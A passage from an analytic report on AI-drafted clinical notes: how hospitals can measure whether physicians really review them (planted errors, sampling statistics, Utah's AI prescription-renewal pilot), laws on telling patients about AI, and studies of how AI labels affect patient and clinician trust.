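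Taylor suggests tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited and the share they edit heavily, to detect changes in vigilance. This is sensible, but a rise in unedited notes could also mean that the software has improved, so a hospital needs to check the notes separately to tell which it is. It also needs data on the edits, and in the pilot Taylor describes, the vendor couldn't supply the share of words edited for most of the notes because of technical problems.

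Experienced physicians may read quickly and well, and some will resent monitoring that treats speed as negligence. If managers set targets for these signals, physicians will have a reason to leave notes open and make trivial edits, and the signals will become useless. A forced one-minute wait before signing would take up to 20 minutes a day for 20 notes, without requiring anyone to read them. Hospitals should mostly use these data to look for trends across a department, and talk to a physician about individual notes only when the times are impossibly short.

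### Planting known errors

None of those signals shows whether a reviewer would catch an error. A hospital can test this by planting errors. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The software would introduce one error into a draft clinical note, such as changing "left" to "right" or removing an allergy. If the physician corrected the error, the software would count it as caught. If the physician tried to sign the note without correcting it, the software would reveal the error and restore the original text before filing anything.

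Planting errors in AI drafts to test reviewers could endanger patients. A software fault could leave a false allergy in a real chart, or a nurse could act on the draft before the physician signs it. Planted errors must never leave the signing screen, and the hospital needs a record of each one so that investigators don't later mistake it for an error the AI made. Using copies of old notes is safer, but then reviewers know they are being tested and may not remember the visit. Staff may also see planted errors as traps. Telling them in advance that some drafts will contain planted errors, and not using the results for discipline, would help.

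A hospital would need a fair number of planted errors to estimate well how many its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 10 out of 30, the best estimate is that they catch a third, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53%. At one planted error a week, collecting 30 for a single physician would take seven months, so measuring a whole department makes more sense. The errors should also resemble the AI scribe's real ones and include omissions, because reviewers who are good at spotting a swapped "left" and "right" may still miss that a symptom was left out.

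No published trial seems to have tested planted errors in live clinical notes, so nobody knows whether they make reviewers more careful or only annoy them.

### Checking a sample

A hospital can check a random sample of entries thoroughly instead of glancing at every one, and use the results to estimate the error rate in the rest.

Suppose reviewers check 300 entries and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. The true rate could be higher, but a sample of 300 would then have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors.

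This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only one in three, as in the study of patient messages, the chance of finding an error in any one entry is *p*/3, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. In a month of 10,000 entries, finding no errors in the same sample would be consistent with up to 300 faulty entries instead of 100.

The table gives the upper limits for samples in which reviewers find no errors. The reading time assumes a 500-word note and a 2,000-word transcript for each entry, at 240 words a minute.

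| Entries checked | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch one in three | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (300 entries) | 9% (900 entries) | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% (100 entries) | 3% (300 entries) | 52 hours |
| 900 | 0.3% (30 entries) | 1% (100 entries) | 156 hours |

Reviewers who catch only a third of errors therefore have to check three times as many entries to support the same claim. Even 156 hours is much less than the roughly 1,700 hours needed to check all 10,000 entries this way.

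Most hospitals will find some errors. Six errors in a sample of 300 would give an estimated error rate of 2%, with an upper limit of about 4%. If reviewers catch only one error in three, the estimate rises to 6% and the upper limit to about 12%. A hospital that finds no errors should check whether its reviewers are missing them before it concludes that its AI scribe is accurate.

A simple random sample can also miss problems in rare but dangerous entries. If 200 of the 10,000 entries contain a new allergy, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Finding no errors in six entries is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. The hospital should therefore sample allergies and other high-risk items separately, and take a new sample after each software update. It can also review entries that an AI checker flagged, but it can't add them to the random sample, because they probably contain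 more errors than the rest.

Getting clinicians to do the reviews can be difficult. In the pilot that Taylor describes, the hospital asked each physician to evaluate about 20 of their own notes. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but half the physicians evaluated 11 or fewer notes despite repeated reminders. A permanent program probably needs paid time for reviews and reviewers who didn't write or sign the notes. Reviewers also need specific questions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which people rated 220 emergency department notes twice on a general quality scale, and the two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

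The record should distinguish entries that someone checked from those that nobody checked. Each of the 300 checked entries can have its own record of the reviewer and the exact version reviewed. The other 9,700 should be labeled something like "part of a sampled batch, not individually verified", with a link to the sampling procedure and its results. If the software listed the reviewer as the verifier of the whole batch, it would falsely record that the reviewer had checked those 9,700 entries.

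The hospital should also decide in advance what it will do if it finds errors in a sample of records. For example, a single serious allergy error could lead to a review of every allergy entry from the same software version.

Sampling can't replace individual signatures where the law requires them. Under the Medicare rule, the responsible person has to authenticate each hospital entry, so a hospital can use sampling only to test how well the signers are checking. Sampling could have a larger role for material with no such requirement, such as data that an AI extracts from old scanned letters.

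### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system in which no person would approve most records individually. Doctronic, a health technology company, has built an AI agent that renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the medicine's label. The agent searches Surescripts, a prescription data network, for a newer prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If the agent's guidelines support a renewal, it prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the case to a physician. The agent can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

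The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterward |
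| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the requirements for moving to phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the move originally required 250 prescriptions in total, and now requires 250 in each group of medicines, plus the office's approval. This is an improvement because the original list had 192 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one per drug. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

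Phase three sets the sample as a percentage of renewals, but a sample's precision depends mostly on how many records it contains. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 50. Even if perfect reviewers found no errors in those 50, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 6%.

The company must log every decision point in the AI system and tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI. Its monthly reports to the state must include the numbers of accepted and denied requests, how often physicians agreed with the AI, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. But the agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. *Healthcare AI: Pilot Updates & Forward Agenda*, a later set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists better EHR and continuity-of-care requirements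 among the office's changes to the pilot.

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. According to the office's FAQ, this physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. In the later phases, the named physician may never have seen the renewal. Under the agreement, the state will not enforce certain professional conduct rules against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. A pharmacist can tell that an AI produced the renewal, but can't tell from the physician's name whether the physician looked at it. A field reading "reviewed before issue", "reviewed afterward" or "not individually reviewed" would show this.

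Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious.

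The 91% figure is more informative than the 97%. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with a bad decision if the AI had failed to ask about a symptom.

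On the other hand, physicians don't always agree with each other, and according to the office's slides, they agreed with the AI about as often as they did with each other. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The company had rated its physicians' disagreements with the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and it has since begun an independent evaluation.

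The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

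The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, so its published results come from renewals that physicians reviewed individually. Those results don't show how well approval by sampling works. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, any continuation is up to the office, and it is unclear whether the office has extended the agreement.

Utah has set explicit thresholds for another company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, and that the next 1,000 must clear a 99% threshold before the company can move to sampling. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, and Doctronic's 91% is well below it. A fixed threshold makes it harder to explain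 away poor results, but it could also pressure reviewers to approve borderline cases.

Utah added three more pilots in October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). One covers first prescriptions for acne, where the AI can no longer rely on a physician's earlier decision to prescribe the drug.

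## Telling patients that an AI was involved

Software and hospital staff use the AI label and the provenance record, but most patients will never open either. They learn that an AI was involved only if someone tells them. Ashoo (2026) points out in *Disclosure Without Control* that the United States has no national rule requiring that patients be told about every use of AI in their care.

Suppose that after the call about the rash, the AI scribe also drafts a message to the patient that sums up the finding and repeats the physician's advice to use a cream. The physician sends it five seconds after it appears on the screen. Whether the clinic must notify the patient that an AI was involved depends on where the clinic is.

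### Where the law requires a notice

California's Assembly Bill 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. Under the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), the law applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, along with instructions for reaching a human. A letter or email must display the disclaimer prominently at the beginning, an online chat must display it throughout, and an audio message must include it at the start and the end. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters don't need a disclaimer.

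None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. The law doesn't define either word, so it's unclear whether the clinic could leave the disclaimer off the rash message after a physician had looked at it for five seconds. The law doesn't cover the letter to the dermatologist, because it isn't a patient communication. It is less clear whether the law covers a visit note that the patient can read online.

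California passed another law on AI in health care in September 2026, but it doesn't change these rules. Its new provisions concern health chatbots and AI that does work requiring a professional license. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) attributes the disclaimer requirement to the new law, but the bill's own digest lists it as existing law. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the bill notes that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require physicians to tell patients about AI. Privacy laws may still apply when software records a visit, as an AI scribe does.

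Texas has two disclosure laws. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment must tell their patients. An AI scribe that only writes down the physician's advice probably falls outside this law. The second law, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026, and the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* shows no amendment since. It applies when a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must notify the patient by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice may be a link to a web page, and it is required even if a clinician reviews the AI's output.

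House Bill 149 requires a notice telling patients they are "interacting with" an AI system, which is hard to apply to the patient with the rash, who spoke only to a physician while the software listened. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the law as covering patients who interact with an AI. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" but expects the authorities to require a notice from any organization that uses AI in relation to care, so a cautious clinic would give one. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the clinic 60 days to fix the problem. Fines start at $10,000 for a violation the clinic could have fixed and $80,000 for one it couldn't.

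The relevant European Union rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left most of Article 50 on schedule. Providers of text-generating AI must mark its output in a machine-readable format. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Patients can't see such a mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) make the same point about deepfakes, for which whoever uses the AI must add a notice that people can perceive without special tools.

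Article 50 requires a visible notice on AI-written text only if someone publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. The draft guidelines excluded private messages and internal documents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. The rash message, the visit note and the referral letter therefore fall outside this duty. A hospital's web page about a measles outbreak would probably fall within it, but the hospital needs no notice if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

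| Rule | What triggers a visible notice | Can human review remove it? | Does the rash message need one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI communicates with a patient about their health | Yes | No, if the physician's five seconds count as review |
| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | No | Probably not |
| Texas HB 149 | A provider uses AI in relation to care | No | Unclear, but a notice is safer |
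| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI writes text that informs the public | Yes, with editorial responsibility | No |

### How an unmeasured review removes the notice

California's exemption sensibly gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each message. It could also make the disclaimer more informative. If clinics add it only when they have to, a patient who sees it can infer that no clinician read the message.

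A California clinic can send an AI-drafted reply without a disclaimer if a licensed physician has read and reviewed it, even if the physician missed an error. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the faulty AI-drafted replies, yet the exemption would have covered those replies too. A law firm warns in a LexBlog post that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security and that review must not become a rubber stamp.

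The statute doesn't require a clinic to measure how much review took place, although a clinic easily could. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word message takes about 38 seconds to read, and five seconds is enough for only 20 words. The software could include the disclaimer by default and remove it only if the message had been open long enough to read and the physician had recorded what they checked it against. This would at least keep the disclaimer on messages that were sent too quickly for anyone to have read them.

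The EU's exemption is stricter. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the reviewer must examine the substance of the text and check its facts; superficial or automated checks don't count. The public must also be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that the exemption lapses if an AI makes material changes after the reviewer signs off. This is similar to linking each review to the exact version the reviewer saw.

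A European hospital has to meet a higher standard of review for a web page about measles than California requires for a message about one patient's possible blood clot. The EU rule makes sense as a protection against misleading the public, but the patient has more to lose from an error than a reader of the web page does.

### What patients know and want

Most Americans want to be told about AI in their care, but few think a provider has used it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI. Only 16% thought a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% thought none had and 46% weren't sure. Of the 16%, fewer than a quarter said they understood extremely or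 very well how the provider had used it.

Many of the 37% are probably wrong, since most of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues surveyed and most of the physicians in the American Medical Association's poll used AI. These surveys don't show how many patients AI has affected, because a physician who uses AI only to summarize research still counts as a user. But the gap between use and awareness is large enough to suggest that current notices, where clinics give them, aren't reaching many people.

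Most of the Pew respondents also wanted to be told about uses of AI that clinicians might consider trivial. About 80% wanted to know if an AI analyzed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained their lab results. The share was 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling. More than half said they had little or no say in whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

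These answers show what people tell surveyors they want. Measuring how people react to a real message with a notice on it requires an experiment.

### The Duke experiment

The most detailed experiment comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed a volunteer panel of almost entirely current and former patients. Between October and December 2023, 1,455 of the panel's 2,511 members responded.

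Over three weeks, each participant received three imagined exchanges between a patient and a clinician, about a routine refill, a side effect, and a scan showing a possible cancer. Physicians wrote one reply to each patient message in their usual style, and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked for accuracy and barely changed. The researchers randomly chose which reply a participant saw and whether it was attributed to an AI, to a human, or to no one. Some participants therefore read an AI's reply attributed to a human, or the reverse.

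Participants rated each reply on three five-point scales. On average, they rated the AI's text higher on all of them:

- **Satisfaction** was 0.30 points higher.
- **Usefulness** was 0.28 points higher.
- **Feeling cared for** was 0.43 points higher.

Overall, 85.0% of the ratings for the AI's replies expressed satisfaction, compared with 75.6% for human replies. The AI's replies were longer and more detailed, which may explain much of the difference.

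The disclosure had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Attributing a reply to an AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with attributing it to a human, and by 0.09 points compared with no statement. In the AI group, 78% of ratings still expressed satisfaction, against 82% in the human group and 81% with no statement. The human and no-statement groups didn't differ significantly, perhaps because people assume a human wrote a message unless someone tells them otherwise.

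Cavalier and colleagues found that the effect of disclosure didn't depend on who had actually written the reply. If the two effects simply add up, a disclosed AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than a human reply with a human's name on it, so patients would still prefer the AI text after learning where it came from. Disclosure reduced the AI text's advantage by less than half. The effect of disclosure also didn't vary with the seriousness of the topic, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

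The researchers then asked participants to rank five disclosure statements, and 893 did. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It was also the shortest, and Duke's health system was adopting it. But popularity is a poor test of a disclosure, and the researchers wrote the statements partly to make patients comfortable. This one names the doctor as the writer and doesn't mention AI, so it misleads patients about who wrote the message when an AI drafted it and the doctor barely changed it.

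Cavalier and colleagues also suggest that patients don't show automation bias, because they rated replies lower when they thought an AI had written them. The experiment can't support this, because physicians had already checked the replies for accuracy, so participants had no wrong replies to accept. Respondents were also older, better educated and more often white than the panel members who didn't respond.

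The researchers expected that patients might get used to AI replies and mind the disclosure less. So far, general attitudes seem to be moving the other way. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in a poll for Ohio State University. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* reports that 47% expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while 10% expected it to improve them. Neither poll tested reactions to an actual message, so patients may now mind disclosure more or less than they did in 2023.

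### How much a doctor's involvement helps

Most AI text in medical records has a clinician's name on it, so it matters whether people trust a doctor working with an AI as much as a doctor alone. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested this in two experiments with 2,280 participants. Everyone read scenarios containing the same medical advice to patients, but the researchers attributed it to an AI, a human physician or a physician working with an AI.

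In the study described in the University of Würzburg's *Little Trust in Dr. ChatGPT* (2024), participants rated advice as less reliable and less empathetic when an AI was involved, even when a doctor was involved too, and were less willing to follow it. They found it about equally easy to understand. The setting was a digital health platform, where the doctor is a stranger, and people might react differently to a doctor they know.

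A survey on documents from clinical trials suggests that human review does recover much of the lost trust. Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,010 people with medical conditions in the United States and Europe how much they would trust such documents:

| How the document came about | "Some" or "a lot" of trust | "A lot" of trust |
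|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it, with no human review | 43.4% | 12.3% |
| An AI wrote it, with human review | 74.7% | 33.4% |
| Humans wrote it without AI | 85.6% | 39.1% |

In the same survey, 92.9% considered it at least somewhat important for research organizations to disclose their use of AI. The article appeared in June 2026, but the answers date from March 2024. Respondents also read descriptions of documents, not the documents themselves, so the figures show what people think they would trust. Their views were not entirely consistent, since two thirds agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images" but fewer than half would trust a document that an AI had written alone.

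Adding the words "with human review" raised trust by 31 percentage points, though respondents knew nothing about how careful the review was. A clinic could gain the same trust by mentioning a review that took five seconds, and the patient couldn't tell. If a notice mentions review, the clinic should be able to produce a record of what the reviewer did.

### Whether trust is in the right place

Patients can be satisfied with a wrong message or distrust a correct one, so their protection depends on correct reliance, which means following sound advice and questioning unsound advice. An experiment can measure this only if some of the text contains errors.

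*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this in two randomized experiments, one with 338 students and one with 563 online workers. Participants saw real discharge instructions from a hospital database beside a version by GPT-4o. The AI's version was correct in half the cases; in the rest, medical details had been altered in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. For some participants, bold type highlighted key passages, including the altered ones.

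Participants generally trusted the correct versions more, but people who habitually relied on AI were worse at telling correct versions from incorrect ones. In the second experiment, participants with an average score for dependence on AI trusted the correct version only 0.2 points more on a five-point scale. That gap shrank by 0.46 points for each additional point of dependence, so by this estimate it would disappear less than half a point above the average score. The bold type made no significant difference.

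All the participants knew that an AI had written the text. They also had the original next to it, which most patients wouldn't have. Knowing that an AI wrote the text wasn't enough to make everyone notice the errors. The experiments can't show whether it helped at all, because nobody read the same text without knowing. The online workers earned only 50 cents each, so some may have read carelessly.

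| Study | What participants judged | What it measured | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | Accurate replies to imagined patients | Satisfaction, usefulness and feeling cared for | Whether patients notice errors |
| Reis and colleagues | Identical advice in scenarios | Perceived reliability and empathy, willingness to follow | Whether people follow the right advice |
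| Edwards and colleagues | Descriptions of trial documents | Stated trust | Reactions to an actual document |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Correct and incorrect discharge instructions | Trust in each version | What people would do next |

None of these four studies followed patients who received real messages about their own care. Someone with a worrying scan might read more carefully than a volunteer imagining one, or might be too anxious to read carefully. Lower willingness to follow advice could also be good or bad, depending on the advice. A notice does harm if it makes the rash patient distrust a correct instruction to use the cream, but it helps if it makes them question a false statement that someone examined their arm.

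### Whether a notice is worth giving

Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosure even though it lowers satisfaction from 82% to 78%. Patients have a right to relevant information about their care, including where a message came from, and hiding it would add to the advantage clinicians already have over them. Such a small drop in satisfaction is also a weak reason to keep patients uninformed.

A second, more practical argument is that a notice could prompt patients to check the facts they know and so catch errors that clinicians miss. The patient was at the visit and knows some things better than anyone else who will read the record. The physician missed the false examination finding, and the dermatologist has no way to recognize it, but the patient knows that nobody looked at their arm. None of the studies tested this, but it would take little effort to try.

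The best argument against notices is that many of them tell patients little. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare statement that a clinic uses AI means little to patients, while technical detail may overwhelm them. The liability insurer TMLT offers Texas physicians several sample notices. One of them, in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, tells patients that the practice uses "technology, including certain artificial intelligence (AI) tools" to run efficiently and improve its services. This is true of most American hospitals, and it doesn't tell patients which texts an AI wrote or what they could do about it.

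Patients would also probably stop reading notices if they received too many, much as physicians stop reading confirmation boxes. If a clinic gave a notice for each use of AI that a majority of the Pew respondents wanted to know about, a single visit might produce notices about the booking, the note, the lab results and the refill. Clinicians have also long used software, including programs that interpret heart tracings or warn about drug interactions, without telling patients.

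Ashoo cites an article by Mello and colleagues, who argue that the duty to notify patients depends on how serious the physical risk is and whether the patient can do anything meaningful with the information. An AI that schedules appointments scores low on both. The message about the rash carries a modest risk, but a patient who is told about the AI can easily correct a mistake. Patients also need to be told about an AI scribe before the visit, because they can't refuse a recording that has already taken place.

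This suggests giving a general notice at registration for background uses, asking the patient before any recording, and putting a specific notice on each AI-drafted message or summary the patient receives. Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose how much to hear about AI, which they call ethically reasonable but hard to implement. On the evidence so far, there is a strong case for telling patients but a weak one for blanket notices, except where the law requires them.

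### Three wordings for the rash message

The clinic could tell the patient with the rash about the AI in several ways. The first wording below follows TMLT's vague sample, the second is the Duke panel's favorite, and the third is invented for this case.

| Wording | Where it appears | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Our clinic uses technology, including AI tools, to improve your care." | A form at registration | The clinic uses AI for something |
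| "This message was written by Dr. Lee with the support of automated tools." | On the message | Software helped in some way |
| "AI drafted this message from a recording of your phone call. Dr. Lee approved it without checking it against the recording. Nobody has examined the rash. If anything here is wrong, reply or call the clinic." | At the top of the message | What the AI did, what the physician did, what is missing and how to correct it |

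The first wording might be enough under Texas law, which allows disclosure through a link to a web page, but it wouldn't help the patient with this message, which may arrive months after they signed the form. The second is short and appealing, but the AI wrote the message and Dr. Lee spent five seconds on it. If no clinician had reviewed the message, neither wording would appear to meet California's requirements, because neither identifies the message as AI-generated or explains how to reach a person.

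The third wording is the most useful because it gives the patient a reason to doubt the examination finding and a way to report it. The clinic's software could assemble this wording from information it already has. The provenance record contains the recording the AI worked from and, if the clinic also records signings, what the physician checked. The EHR usually records that the visit was by telephone. It would be better to use that information to stop the false finding before the physician signs the note.

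The third wording also has drawbacks. It is several times as long as the one the Duke panel preferred, and the studies of trust suggest that patients would rate the message lower. Physicians may dislike telling patients that they didn't check something. But a clinic that finds the sentence too embarrassing to send can have the physician check the message and change the sentence to "Dr. Lee checked this against the recording".

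None of the four studies tested a notice like this. A clinic could send each of two wordings to a random half of its patients and count how many in each group report a real mistake. Checking a sample of the same messages against the recordings would show how many mistakes there were to find. This would measure whether a notice helps patients catch errors, rather than whether they like it.

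## How later clinicians and software treat labeled entries

A dermatologist who sees an AI label on the letter about the rash should question the examination finding but still trust the rest. The patient did phone about an itchy rash on the left forearm, whether or not software wrote the letter. If the label makes the dermatologist doubt the whole letter, they have to recheck everything or learn to ignore labels.

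### Trusting the right entries

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured how often clinicians accepted correct AI recommendations and rejected wrong ones. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases each, with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for each case. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the correct ones.

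The first row of this table uses those rates. The other two rows use invented rates to show how two kinds of label might affect a set of 900 right entries and 100 wrong ones.

| Situation | Right entries trusted | Wrong entries trusted | Right entries doubted needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from Choudhury and colleagues | 84% | 50 of 100 | 144 of 900 |
| A label that lowers trust in everything | 64% | 30 of 100 | 324 of 900 |
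| A label that shows what to check | 84% | 20 of 100 | 144 of 900 |

The label that lowers trust in all entries makes readers doubt 20 more wrong entries but also 180 more correct ones, without making them better at telling the two apart. A survey that measured only trust in wrong entries would make this label seem effective.

Readers may also accept an entry they doubt. Participants rated the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point trust scale, before anyone told them which were wrong, but still accepted half of them. A hospital that tests a label should therefore count the errors readers catch as well as ask how they feel about the text.

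### What experiments with clinicians have found

No published experiment seems to have given clinicians the same chart with and without an AI label and counted the errors they caught. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 88 concerned diagnosis and only 11 documentation and administration. The best evidence on labels therefore comes from studies of diagnostic advice in test cases.

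In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI. Two of the eight pieces of advice were wrong.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how often they reached the right diagnosis, whether the advice was good or bad. It didn't significantly affect the other physicians' ratings or accuracy either. Wrong advice did harm regardless of its label, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

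A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. But all the advice was correct, so the higher accuracy could reflect more willingness to follow advice rather than better judgment.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to protect clinicians enough, and a label alone on a note is a much weaker warning than a course on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases with ChatGPT available. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

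Removing the label can affect how readers judge a text, because they guess who wrote it anyway, and guess badly. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts told AI-written medical reports from human ones with 60% accuracy, compared with about 50% expected from guessing on an even mix. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians did no better than chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Readers may trust an unlabeled AI draft simply because it reads well.

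In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested 4,976 members of the general public and found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. Readers assumed that an AI had written the labeled headlines without human supervision. If clinicians make the same assumption about the AIAST code, they will distrust even a note that a physician checked line by line, unless the chart also shows the check.

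Labeling can also affect how people treat unlabeled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on social media, describes an experiment in which people who saw labels on AI-generated images became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. The reason may be that people assume unlabeled content is human work, as *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests. If clinicians reading a chart make the same assumption, they would give extra credit to AI text that lost its label when someone copied it. Clinicians may react differently from social media users, but the possibility is worth testing.

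### Pointing to the claim that needs checking

Some false statements are impossible to spot without the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI wrote that a clinician had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the condition was getting worse. The full record showed that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening hadn't been done. The invented reason is plausible, so a general warning about AI wouldn't prompt a reader to question it, but a mark showing that the record contained no source for it might.

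Every fact in the AI summaries at NYU Langone, a New York health system, now links to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The health system made this change after a study in which attending physicians found more inaccuracies in notes that began as AI drafts. The links help later readers as much as the signer, provided the signed version keeps them.

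The most useful label for the rash letter would be a short remark beside the finding that reads "Drafted by AI from a phone call. Nobody examined the skin." The dermatologist could then disregard that line and keep the rest. A general banner reading "This letter contains AI-generated content" takes up about as much space, but the dermatologist would have to work out which line to disregard.

A similar remark could record what the signer could not check. One physician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* assumed that the software accurately captured visits in languages the physician didn't speak. A later reader who speaks the patient's language could easily ask the patient again, but has no reason to without knowing that the signer couldn't check the entry.

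### How physicians judge colleagues who use AI

A label also affects the reputation of whoever signed the entry. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested this with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals. Each clinician read one of three versions of a story in which a physician recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The physician used no AI, used AI as the main tool for making the decision, or used it only for verification.

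| The physician in the story | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) | Patient's healthcare experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
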